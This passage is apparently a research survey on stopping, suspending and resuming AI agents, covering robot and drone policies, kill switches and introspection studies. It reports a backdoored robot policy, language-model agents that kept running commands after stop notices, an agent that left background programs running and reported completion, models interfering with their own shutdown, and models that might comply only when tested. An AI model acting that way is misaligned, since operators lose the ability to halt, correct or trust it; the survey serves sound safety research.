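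In *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (2015), Harland, Morley and colleagues combine the two schemes. In their version of the story, CALO cancels the clearance request when Alice suspends the task and sends it again when she resumes. They also distinguish aborting a task from dropping it, which means halting without clean-up. Dropping is appropriate when a goal has already succeeded or no longer matters, or when an emergency leaves no time to clean up. Dropping resembles a category 0 stop, while aborting is closer to category 1, because the system takes time to clean up before it shuts down.

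These schemes depend heavily on the programmer to foresee what each plan might leave behind. The 2007 paper also assumes that abort-methods never fail and always finish. If one does fail, the agent stops running it. That may be tolerable when the abort-method sends a message to a manager, but a robot that fails while setting down a bottle still has to deal with the bottle.

### What the explicit goal contributes

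A BDI agent's explicit goal and plans record what it is doing, which determines what it has to clean up. In the 2007 scheme, the agent adds a belief a(v) when plan v starts and removes it when the plan ends. It uses these beliefs both to continue the task and to coordinate the clean-up, so they form a modest explicit self-model. They are arguably second-order, since they represent plans, which are themselves representations. But they are little more than labels, and the agent can use them without understanding what it means to have a plan.

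A learned policy can do without such a record if the current observation is enough to determine the right clean-up, meaning that every history ending in that observation calls for the same one. Holding still meets this condition in SAFI's tasks. The policy receives camera images and readings of the robot's own position, which show whether the gripper has closed on something, and how the bottle got into the gripper does not matter.

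Liu and colleagues also tested whether a policy can recognise forbidden behaviour from the scene when the instruction does not identify it. They used a backdoored policy, whose training data included a hidden trigger. When a particular box was present, the policy tended to move it to a certain part of the table, even when the instruction was the same as for an ordinary task. After takeover, the backdoored policy did this in 87.5% of episodes and SAFI in none. In 87.5% of episodes, SAFI kept the arm within 3 centimetres of its position at takeover without letting go of anything. When the box was absent, SAFI completed 96% of ordinary tasks.

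The scene therefore contained enough information to determine that the policy should stop and, in most cases, how it should hold. But the trigger was an object in the scene, so stopping did not require inferring anything about the past.

Alice's paper does not meet the condition. Her half-finished draft looks the same whether or not CALO has written to her manager, so an assistant that saw only the draft could not tell whether there was a request to cancel. A robot that must return a bottle to where it came from has the same difficulty. An arm holding the bottle above the table may have taken it from the rack or the refrigerator, and the camera image may be identical in both cases.

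A recurrent policy could carry the missing information in its hidden state instead of in an explicit goal, or the robot could leave a trace in the environment, such as an open refrigerator door. Training could then teach the policy to respond to that information, as SAFI trains a policy to respond to a closed gripper.

The explicit record lets an agent combine clean-up routines without having seen the combination before. If a programmer writes one routine for a plan to boil water and another for a plan to fetch a bottle, a BDI agent that has started both plans can turn off the stove and put the bottle back. A learned policy might also manage this, but SAFI's experiments do not test it because they forbid only one task at a time.

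## Does a policy work properly when it is given control back?

A BDI agent checks whether its plan still applies before it resumes a suspended task, but a learned policy makes no such check. When an override ends, the policy computes its next action from what it observes and remembers. This can go wrong if the robot is in a position that rarely came up in training, or if the policy's memory is a poor guide to the situation after something else has been in control.

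The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler backup, which takes over when the first controller's actions could be unsafe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the traditional design then keeps control forever, and that there was little work on switching back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version that returns control once the system is "safe and stable". A drone flying steadily and well away from other aircraft could meet that condition even if the learned controller's memory still misrepresented the traffic.

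### Resuming from an unfamiliar position

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) tested how well policies continue from a bad position. The tests began from simulated moments when a robot arm had gone off course, for example by losing its grip on an object. Six policies took over from those moments with the original instruction. In one of the two simulators, every policy succeeded at least 85% of the time from the normal start, but the best at recovering did so in only 64.4% of trials. Another policy's success rate fell from 98.8% to 48.0%. The policies had no record of what had happened before they took over, so faulty memory cannot explain the drop.

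These figures don't show how often a typical handback fails, because Li and colleagues kept only moments from which a set of reference policies recovered in 10% to 90% of trials. The researchers also created some of these situations artificially, by adding noise to a policy's movements or having people steer the arm off course by remote control.

In the other simulator, policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of the situations that came from their own failures, while other policies recovered from 58% to 70% of the same situations. Some gap is inevitable when a policy is tested on its own failures, but people often override a policy because it is failing and then hand control back to it. An operator could help by moving the robot somewhere familiar before handing back control. People who intervene in *RaC* (2025), a method for collecting robot training data, do this before demonstrating the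 correction. The method then ends the episode, so its data don't show how the policy behaves after handback.

### Why it matters who chose an action

Conrad and colleagues studied the effect on memory. Their simulated drone crosses a square 20 metres wide at 1.5 metres per second, among ten other aircraft that change heading at random. It observes at most the three nearest aircraft, and this information is often old or missing. The destination is repeatedly visible for half a second, then hidden for four. A policy without memory reached the destination in about 10% of training episodes, even with just three other aircraft.

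During an override, a supervisor chooses the drone's turns while the policy's memory keeps updating. The standard recurrent policy's input includes the recent turns, but not whether the policy or the supervisor chose them.

An example from Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, shows why this could matter. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's choices learns that the opened box contains the prize. Suppose the model now has to choose without knowing where the prize is. If it treats its own random choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain of finding the prize, although the true probability is one half:

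P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2

Here do(a) means the model chose action a itself. An expert's action gives the model evidence about the world, but the model's own action gives it none until it observes the result.

Similarly, a left turn by the drone suggests there may be traffic on the right if a safety system with better sensors made the turn, but not if the policy did. The drone's policy learns from rewards rather than by copying an expert, so it won't necessarily make the model's mistake, but it lacks the same information.

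### Matched flights

To measure the harm from interruptions, Conrad and colleagues ran each flight twice with the same random seed, so both started under the same conditions. The policy flew throughout one flight, while in the other a supervisor took over for 10 or 20 steps (one or two seconds). The main experiment used 500 pairs per condition.

The five supervisors behaved very differently. One steered towards the destination with exact knowledge of the traffic, and another turned away from the nearest aircraft. A third followed hand-written rules and had the same observations as the policy. A hostile supervisor steered away from the destination and towards traffic, though not into an immediate collision. The last, which was not used in training, held its heading, as a drone might after losing its radio link.

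The standard recurrent policy collided after handback in 15% of pairs in which the uninterrupted flight did not collide. In 23% of pairs, it failed to complete a mission that the uninterrupted flight completed. The hostile supervisor caused the most lost missions, 25% after one second and 30% after two. The supervisor with exact knowledge caused the fewest, but even helpful overrides caused some missions to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

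The researchers excluded pairs with a collision during the override or in the 1.5 seconds after it, so that they would not blame the policy for a crash the supervisor had caused. This also excluded any crash the policy itself caused in those 1.5 seconds.

A second problem could make the harm look larger than it is. Both rates count pairs in which only the interrupted flight went wrong and ignore pairs in which only the uninterrupted one did. If two unrelated flights each had a 20% chance of colliding, only the interrupted one would collide in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of pairs. Matched flights are more alike than unrelated ones, so chance should contribute less, but even a harmless nudge in dense traffic would produce a rate above zero.

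One long override did more harm than several short ones with the same total length. Four overrides of five steps led to lost missions in about 30% of pairs, two of ten steps in 37%, and one of 20 steps in 48%. Three overrides of ten steps led to lost missions in only 35% of pairs, although they lasted 30 steps in total instead of 20. These rates are all higher than in the main experiment, so the differences between them are more informative than the rates themselves.

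### Transplanting the memory

During uninterrupted flights, linear probes predicted the next turn from the policy's hidden state with a score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. They scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the drone's position and 0.72 for the distance to the nearest aircraft. They also recovered positions and distances from three seconds earlier, with scores of 0.55 to 0.64.

After an interruption, the probes did worse, especially on the next turn and past facts. Their performance on current facts fell less, probably because new observations replace those facts. The quarter of flights that lost the most readable information had a lost-mission rate of 54%, compared with 39% for the quarter that lost the least. This link remained after the researchers adjusted for how far the override had moved the drone, its heading error and the nearest aircraft. But lower probe scores do not prove that the information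 is gone, since the network may store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

An override changes both the drone's position and the policy's memory. To separate the two effects, Conrad and colleagues replayed an uninterrupted flight up to the moment of handback, then replaced the policy's memory with its memory from the matching interrupted flight. The drone's position and current observation stayed the same. Collisions rose by 4.6%, presumably percentage points, so a change in memory alone can cause collisions.

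But the transplant creates a mismatch that a real handback does not. The transplanted memory comes from a flight along a different path, so even a perfect record of that flight would be wrong for the drone that receives it. The test therefore shows that the policy relies on its memory, but it doesn't show that an override leaves the memory wrong about the interrupted flight itself. A useful control would be to transplant memory from an uninterrupted flight that had taken a similar detour. If that caused as many collisions, the mismatch would be enough to explain the result.

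The effects of an interruption can also last. When the researchers gave the interrupted and uninterrupted policies identical observations after handback, the difference between their memories shrank quickly. In real flights it shrank much more slowly, because different memories lead to different turns, which lead to different observations, which keep the memories different.

### Why clearing the memory does not help

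Resetting the policy's memory when it regained control made collisions more frequent. The reset removes whatever the override distorted, but also everything the policy had remembered about the traffic and the destination. Freezing or blanking the observations during the override did not reliably help either.

Industrial control has an older version of this problem. A proportional-integral controller sets its output from the current error and a running sum of past errors. Suppose an operator runs a heater by hand for 60 seconds while the room stays 2 degrees too cold. If the controller keeps adding up the error, its sum grows by 120, and with a weight of 0.1 this adds 12 units to its output when it regains control. A switch from manual to automatic without such a jolt is called "bumpless transfer". *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer*, from a university course, recommends dealing with a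 runaway sum by measuring, where possible, the signal the equipment actually received. Another remedy is to set the sum at handback so that the controller's first output matches the operator's last.

That works because engineers know what the sum means. Nobody knows what values the 64 numbers in the drone policy's hidden state should have after an override, so the policy has to learn how to update them.

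### Two extra inputs

Conrad and colleagues gave the policy two more inputs at every step. One is the turn it proposed on the previous step, and the other is a flag that is 1 if a supervisor replaced that turn and 0 otherwise. They tried three ways of using them:

- The dual-feature design processes the new inputs separately from the ordinary observations, then feeds both into one memory.
- The dual-memory design keeps a separate memory for each and combines them only when choosing an action.
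- The gated design uses the new inputs to rescale and shift the features of the ordinary observations before they reach the memory.

All three did better than the standard policy, and without interruptions they succeeded about as often or more often.

| Test | Standard policy | Three designs |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions after scheduled overrides | 15% | 4–6% |
| Missions lost after scheduled overrides | 23% | 7–14% |
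| Missions lost when overrides became likelier near traffic | 47% | 24–38% |
| Missions lost after overrides by a person | 65% | 21–25% |

In the best case, collisions after scheduled overrides fell by 74% and lost missions by 69%. The standard policy trained with the same random overrides, so lack of practice cannot explain its worse results. The improvement must come from the new inputs, the way the designs process them, or both. The researchers did not report results after handback with only the flag or only the proposed turn, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

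Other work shows that recurrent networks benefit from information about past actions. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents did better when their previous action was an input. *Mind the Execution Gap* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent whose commands could arrive late, out of order or not at all. The agent's memory linked its observations to commands that had not taken effect. Supplying the action that had actually occurred raised its score by 13% to 19% of its normal level under random delays, lost commands and reordering. The gains were reliable only when the agent had trained with that kind of input.

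The standard drone policy already receives the turns that took place, so it has the information that Wen and colleagues had to add. The drone designs add what the policy had proposed and whether something else was in control.

### Leaving overridden steps out of training

The drone policies learn by PPO, a policy-gradient method whose usual update would, during an override, give the policy credit or blame for a turn that never happened. Conrad and colleagues therefore set the actor's learning signal to zero on overridden steps:

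Ãₜ = Âₜ if the policy was in control at step t, and 0 otherwise

Here Âₜ estimates how much better than expected the action was. The memory keeps running during the overridden steps, and the critic, which estimates future reward, still learns from them. The researchers trained the standard policy under the same conditions, so leaving out these steps does not explain why the new designs did better.

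Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) prove in *SafeExplorer* that a basic policy-gradient update that leaves out the overridden steps is correct on average if a fixed supervisor takes over in a fixed set of states. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices, the supervisor's choices and the environment's responses. Only the probabilities of the policy's choices depend on the parameters being trained. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating that sum with respect to those parameters leaves only the policy's terms.

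However, the update improves the reward that the policy and supervisor earn together. If overrides lower that reward, the policy still has an incentive to stay out of the states that trigger them. The theorem therefore does not show that policy-gradient methods are safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. In the drone's training, overrides began at random times, so the policy could do little to avoid them. A pilot who stepped in only near traffic would give it more opportunity to do so.

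Leaving out these steps is also not enough to train a good policy. When Daneshmand and colleagues tried this alone, it produced the lowest reward of any variant in one of their three simulated robots. Their full method also corrects the critic's estimates and trains the policy to imitate the supervisor's successful rescues. Even then, the policy for a four-legged robot earned less reward with the supervisor switched off, so a policy trained with a supervisor may come to depend on it.

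### Do the two inputs amount to a self-model?

Many animals use signals much like the drone's extra inputs. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes signals that carry information about an animal's own movements to its sensory system, which helps separate sensations the animal causes from those the world causes. When a cricket chirps, a single neuron carries this signal and suppresses the neurons that respond to sound. Nematodes also have such signals, so an animal does not need a concept of itself to use them.

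Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, discusses a similar distinction in people. The feeling of being in control comes from low-level processing, which on one theory compares the predicted result of a movement with the actual one. A judgement such as "I did that" also depends on beliefs and context, so it can differ from the feeling. For example, someone alone in a room may not feel that they caused something, but still conclude that they must have.

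The drone's inputs resemble the low-level signal at most. They include information about the agent itself: what it proposed and whether the proposal took effect. But the policy does not have to infer that it has lost control, because the vehicle supplies that flag, and the policy uses the information only to steer. An explicit self-model would have to be usable for something else, such as reporting which turns were its own, so the inputs support an implicit representation at best.

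In one test, a supervisor took over whenever another aircraft came within 2 metres. The dual-memory design, which most resembles a separate self-model, lost about 47% of missions, little better than the standard policy. The dual-feature design lost 24% and the gated design 29%. Conrad and colleagues suggest that information about overrides helps more when it shapes the memory of the surroundings than when it is combined with that memory only when the policy chooses an action.

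These results give limited support to the idea that representing its own actions helps an agent resume after an interruption. The policy's extra inputs made no difference to how effectively the supervisor took control.

### One drone in a flat plane

A simple simulation is enough to show that a harmless override can lead to a harmful handback. It also makes the transplant possible, because nobody could repeat a real flight exactly and change only the policy's memory. But we can't infer much about real aircraft from its collision rates, because the simulated drone cannot climb, slow down or hover, and the other aircraft do not react to it. A drone that could hover might wait a few seconds after handback while new observations corrected its memory.

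The evidence about human pilots comes from one operator and 40 interrupted flights per design. Conrad and colleagues also call for more training runs with different random seeds, which matters because two networks with the same design can learn to use their memory differently. They expect the problem to affect other policies that depend on history, but they tested only one kind of recurrent network on one task.

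## Do language-model agents, which can describe themselves, stop more reliably?

The drone policy needed an extra input to identify which turns were its own. A language-model agent has far more information about its own actions, because it acts by writing. A program gives the model a task, runs whichever command the model writes, adds the result to a transcript, and sends the whole transcript back for the next step. The model can read what it has done so far and can usually answer if someone asks what it is doing. It therefore has at least a modest explicit self-model, because it can use the record of its activity for something besides the activity. If a self-model makes an agent interruptible, these agents should be easy to stop.

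### Asking an agent to halt

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested this directly. An agent had to check a server's health by running commands of its own choice, typically for disk space, memory and load, and then write a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice to stop, run nothing more and report what it had done. The notice appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

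GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 trials. After the stop notice, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining work. When the notice was in the command output, their final summaries never mentioned it. When it was in the conversation, they mentioned it in all 20 trials, but they tended to finish the task first.

An agent may be right to ignore a notice in command output, because whoever controls the server can put any instruction there. This justification is much weaker for ignoring a message in the conversation, which models normally treat as an instruction.

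Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the notice appeared in the command output. It completed the task in all ten trials without a notice, so it wasn't stopping early regardless of the notice. On a simulated task, Gemini stopped in all 20 trials, while five other models, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in at most five of 20 each. All six models can describe what they are doing, so that ability isn't enough to make an agent stop.

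Being partway through a task doesn't fully explain the failures either. When a notice at login told agents to stay off the server, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in 20 of 20 trials, though it never stopped midway. This resembles the robot policies that suppressed a forbidden task from the start but completed it after a takeover. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, withdrawing at login in only 11 of 20 trials. The comparison is rough because the two notices differed in wording and the tasks in length. The samples are also small, and most of these models were well behind the strongest ones by late 2026.

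### An agent that said it was done

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, argue that language-model agents lack a self-model. They ran six agents for two weeks with access to email, chat, file storage and a command line. By "self-model" they mean an agent's knowledge of its own competence and resources, which would let it recognise that a task is beyond it and hand over to its owner. An agent could lack this knowledge and still say exactly what it is doing.

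In one of the main examples, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then monitor the file. Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly said that they would waste resources and create programs that would be hard to shut down later. It then left both programs running and offered to build a larger version.

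Ash could therefore describe the problem without acting on the description. But a missing self-model may not be the best explanation. The same researcher had earlier asked Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. Only the earlier request included an end condition, so Ash may have followed each request too literally. Similarly, in the other case behind the claim, two agents kept enlarging their records of past conversations without telling their owner about the storage this used.

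The background programs also make it harder to reach a safe state. Once started, they run without the model, so they would keep running if an operator halted Ash. A belief-desire-intention agent would need an abort-method to handle this, and Ash would need to remember that the programs exist and shut them down before it stopped.

In another case, Ash wrote more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again whenever somebody new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues do not use this as evidence for the missing self-model, because the software called Ash whenever a message arrived, and Ash had no means of filtering messages or halting its own processing. In Frankfurt's terms, it was like a driver whose brakes had failed. They conclude that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed.

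During the software's periodic background checks, an agent could stay silent by returning a fixed code that the software would not pass on. Chat messages had no similar code, so Ash could not keep its word, and no one could find out whether it would have stayed silent if it could.

### Changing a request midway

Users may want to change a task instead of cancelling it. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied this with 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They rewrote each request to omit a detail, contain a mistake or include an unnecessary condition. A later message supplied the detail, corrected the mistake or withdrew the condition. By default, this message arrived 60% of the way through the actions that the agent had taken for the original request.

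Withdrawing a condition changes much less than withdrawing a task. For example, a shopper might ask for a red kettle and then say the colour doesn't matter. Nobody in the study cancelled a whole task, so the study provides no success rate for cancelling one. The table shows how often agents completed the task after the user withdrew a condition, and how often they met the same final goal when no message arrived.

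| Model | With the message | Without the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 16% |
| Qwen3 | 28% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 19% | 13% |

The message helped every model, but even the best one failed in almost half of the tasks. The researchers intended the extra condition to change the right answer, but some agents succeeded without the message, so the condition apparently didn't always change it.

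These failures don't all come from the interruption. Opus 4.5 completed 55% of tasks after an added detail and 54% after a correction, almost the same as after a withdrawn condition. The figures may reflect how well each model handles websites in general. The message does seem to have caused a few of the failures. Mistral Large 3 failed ten of the 21 tasks it had completed without the message, and Opus 4.5 failed six of its 50. Some of these could be due to chance, because an agent doesn't act identically on every run.

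One example shows how an agent can register a change to its task without carrying it out. A user asked how walking to a university compared with driving there, then specified a new starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the map's form and compared times for the wrong route. The old entry was left over from the earlier task, like a bottle still held in a robot arm's gripper. In a successful run, the agent edited the form and recalculated both routes.

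Late changes were hardest for the robot arms, but Opus 4.5 handled them better than early ones. Its success rate was 47% when the message came a fifth of the way through the task and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. Zou and colleagues suggest that large models can reuse the work they have already done and repair only the part that has changed.

### Interrupting a chain of reasoning

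Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted three such models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, on mathematics and programming problems. They first let the model finish its reasoning, then kept only the first 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of it, added an interruption and had the model continue from there.

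| Interruption | What the model receives | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | A marker that ends the reasoning and calls for an answer | "Leakage": the reasoning continues inside the answer, which can be ten times its usual length |
| Speed-up | A request to answer sooner | "Panic": the model abandons its reasoning almost at once, and accuracy falls by up to 30% |
| Update | New information that changes the problem | "Self-doubt": the model questions the update and continues with the old problem |

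Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates came late. The names of the failures describe patterns in the text and don't imply that the models have feelings.

Leakage is the failure most relevant to stopping, because an override that blocks one outlet for an activity does not end it if the model has another. A hard interruption is an override that closes the section in which the model reasons, but the model often continues reasoning in its answer. In programming tasks, the strictest version made the model start writing code immediately, and it often continued its reasoning in the code's comments.

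The researchers reduced self-doubt by adding a few sentences in the model's own voice, stating that the user had provided the update and that the model needed to revise its reasoning. This eliminated the loss of accuracy on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder mathematics and programming problems.

So a self-description that the model did not write changed its behavior, much as a false message redirected the agent in Causal Self-Talk. But the added sentences also presented the update as trustworthy, and that reassurance may have mattered more than the first-person wording. The models did slightly worse when Wu and colleagues put the update in a user's message without these sentences, but this changed the speaker as well as removing the reassurance, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

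Every interruption in the study still required the model to give an answer, so the results show how well a model adapts or finishes early, not whether it will stop when told to drop the problem.

### Can models report their own internal states?

A transcript records what an agent wrote, but not the network's internal state at the time. If a model could accurately report that state, an operator might learn of an intended action early enough to prevent it. Ordinary conversation can't show whether a model has this ability, because models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, and can produce similar descriptions without examining their own internal state.

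Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing the model's internal state and checking whether its report changed too. Lindsey first recorded the model's activations as it prepared to discuss a word, such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector representing the concept. Lindsey then added this vector to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

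At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own reply.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an override. Lindsey forced a model to reply with a random word, then asked whether it had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey injected the matching concept into the model's activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting it after the reply had no such effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier state to judge whether it chose an output, whereas the drone policy had to receive that information from outside. This judgement can be wrong,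 since the injection led the model to accept a word it had not chosen.

Whether a model reports an injection also depends on its training and on the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections at one strength. After the researchers removed an activation direction associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found signs of detection inside a Qwen model that denied any injection in its answers. Adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

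Models do not report some other internal states. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. Researchers could still decode the state where the model formed its answer, and the model could be trained to name it without error. But when the researchers simply asked about it, the model reported it no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

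The positive results may also have a simpler explanation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an injection makes a model's state unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections at rates above chance, often classed these trials as injections too. Even when the researchers added an answer option for manipulation by text, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

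Singh and colleagues argue that a correct report doesn't establish a second-order representation, though they don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection. A model could follow a simple rule to print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity crossed a threshold, without representing those activations as its own. Proust made much the same argument about people and memory. Lindsey, too, treats a second-order representation as one criterion for introspective awareness, and the experiments provide only indirect evidence of it.

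Evidence from models' predictions about themselves is also divided. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning access to information about their behaviour that an outside observer could not infer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to predict its own behaviour, which it did better than a second model trained on records of the first. But when researchers asked models to judge language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but not reliable.

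### Does introspection help a model stop?

Neither the injection experiments nor the halt experiment measured both introspection and stopping in the same model. Comparing models across studies wouldn't establish whether the two are related. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's tests, and Opus 4.5 did best when web users changed their minds, but these are different models, and greater general ability could explain both results.

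Lindsey tested a form of internal control by telling models to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a word unrelated to it, such as "aquariums". The word's representation was weaker when models were told not to think about it, but in most models it remained above the level for unrelated words. Lindsey notes that this control may not require introspection. Adjusting what is represented during a task is also different from ending the task.

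A better approach is to give a model more knowledge of its internal workings and see what changes. Geiping (2026) did this in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, using models made of many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process each piece of text. Geiping trained the models to answer questions such as which expert a given layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". The answer isn't in the text, but researchers can check it. The models learned to answer many such questions, including some about words in their own earlier replies, with little loss of general ability.

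Honesty, truthfulness and faithfulness stayed broadly the same after this training. A model can therefore gain accurate knowledge of its own workings without behaving much better or worse. Geiping did not test stopping, but researchers could run the trained and untrained versions through Munirathinam's server task. If both stopped equally often, this would count against a general benefit from self-knowledge, but it would not rule out a benefit from knowing one's current goal, which is different from knowing which expert processed a word.

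### When an agent can reason about its own shutdown

A self-model could also make an agent harder to stop. To work around a shutdown deliberately, an agent must represent that the shutdown would keep it from finishing its task and that some available action would prevent this. Yoo and colleagues' agent did something similar when it used predictions of its own freezing reflex to plan its route. A language model might work around even a kind of shutdown it has never undergone, because it can draw on what people have written about shutting machines down.

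Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Munirathinam favours the explanation that the drive to complete the task outweighs the request to stop. Under this explanation, the model needs no concern for its own survival, because shutdown is an obstacle to finishing the task. The model may instead treat continuing to run as valuable in itself, or imitate stories about machines that do. Or it may receive conflicting instructions and give the task priority over the shutdown.

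These explanations predict different behaviour. If a model interferes only to finish its task, the interference should stop when no work is left. If conflicting instructions are the cause, it should stop when the instructions clearly put the shutdown first. A model that acted to keep itself running might interfere in both situations. According to Munirathinam, Schlatter and colleagues found in 2025 that some models interfered even after an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. This makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't show whether the models interfered to finish the task or to preserve themselves. Interference alone is not evidence of a self-model, since much simpler systems can learn to avoid interruption without one.

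Knowing about a shutdown could help an agent prepare for a planned stop, as Orseau and Armstrong wanted, by saving its work and ending its background programs. This knowledge does not give the agent a reason to resist. How the agent responds depends on what its training has rewarded and on how it ranks the shutdown request against its task.

Self-knowledge may also make unreliable stopping harder to detect. Lindsey suggests that introspection could make models more transparent, but might also help them deceive people. Geiping's trained models may have been slightly more aware of evaluations, though the evidence is tentative. An agent that recognised a shutdown test could comply during the test and resist in ordinary use. Operators would then have to rely on its cooperation unless they could stop it from outside the model.

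## How are reliable stops built and tested in deployed systems?

Designers of deployed systems usually put the stop outside the policy, so that it works whatever the policy computes. The emergency stop on an industrial arm, for example, acts on the motors. A language-model agent depends on the servers that run the model and the software that executes its commands, so an operator who controls either can stop the agent without its cooperation. GPT-4o ignored every stop notice in Munirathinam's server test, but it could not have run another command if the software had blocked its commands.

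### The interruptibility principle

The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes this design in a principle called interruptibility. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, which has no legal force. The principle requires that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. It does not cover what an agent learns from being stopped, which is the subject of Orseau and Armstrong's work on safe interruptibility.

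Under this principle, developers build stop mechanisms that run outside the agent's reasoning and have system-level privileges. Deployers decide how serious a problem must be before they intervene. Whoever controls the agent's environment has to halt the agent and, when necessary, reverse its effects.

Developers should also offer milder measures than shutting the agent down, for example for when an agent that handles a shop's refunds starts approving far too many.

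| Step | What the operator does | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Limits the rate of refunds | Approve refunds slowly |
| Pausing | Holds the agent where it is | Nothing until the operator resumes it |
| Isolation | Cuts its access to the payment system | Answer customers' questions |
| Termination | Ends the agent's process | Nothing |

If the agent normally approves 60 refunds a minute and the operator limits it to two, it will approve 20 during a ten-minute review instead of 600. The limit causes little disruption if the alarm is false, but it is a poor response to an agent that can do serious damage with a single action.

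Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework whose last step is a "non-recoverable kill switch". This can make cleaning up harder, because an agent that no longer exists cannot run a clean-up routine like those of CALO, the software assistant that cancelled its own requests, so something else has to clean up. Google Cloud has proposed "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse each group as a unit. For example, if an agent had booked a flight and a hotel for the same trip, the operator could cancel both together. This works only for actions that can be reversed.

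Some government guidance and company policies call for keeping the stop outside the agent's control. Singapore's technology regulator recommends that kill switches run on a separate control system that the agent cannot alter. Huawei's policy for its HarmonyOS operating system forbids agents from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a process.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes an external system for stopping the models the company uses in research. It covers training, evaluation and data processing. Researchers write a program, called a job or workload, that runs an experiment. To get output from a model, the job sends a request to an inference engine, which is the model running on the company's processors.

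ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. The job registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and gives it an identifier.
2. The job attaches this identifier to every request it sends to an engine.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces output only if the answer is yes.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends an instruction to Control Room, which marks the identifier as stopped.
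5. The next time the engine checks, Control Room refuses permission and the engine rejects the request.

The identifier lets the stop target a single job. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, one job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. Switching off an engine would therefore interrupt unrelated work, while the dangerous job could continue on other engines.

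A job can continue for up to 35 seconds after the stop instruction. OpenAI says this is because the system caches permissions, storing recent answers for reuse, to cope with the number of requests (The Indian Express, *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*). As a simplified example, suppose an engine reuses each permission for 35 seconds before asking again. A stop that arrives just after a renewal takes 35 seconds to work, while one that arrives just before the next renewal works almost at once. If stops arrive at random, the average delay is 17.5 seconds. An agent that issues a command every five seconds could issue seven more in the worst case. Reusing permissions for half as long would halve the delay but double the number of checks. OpenAI intends to eliminate the delay.

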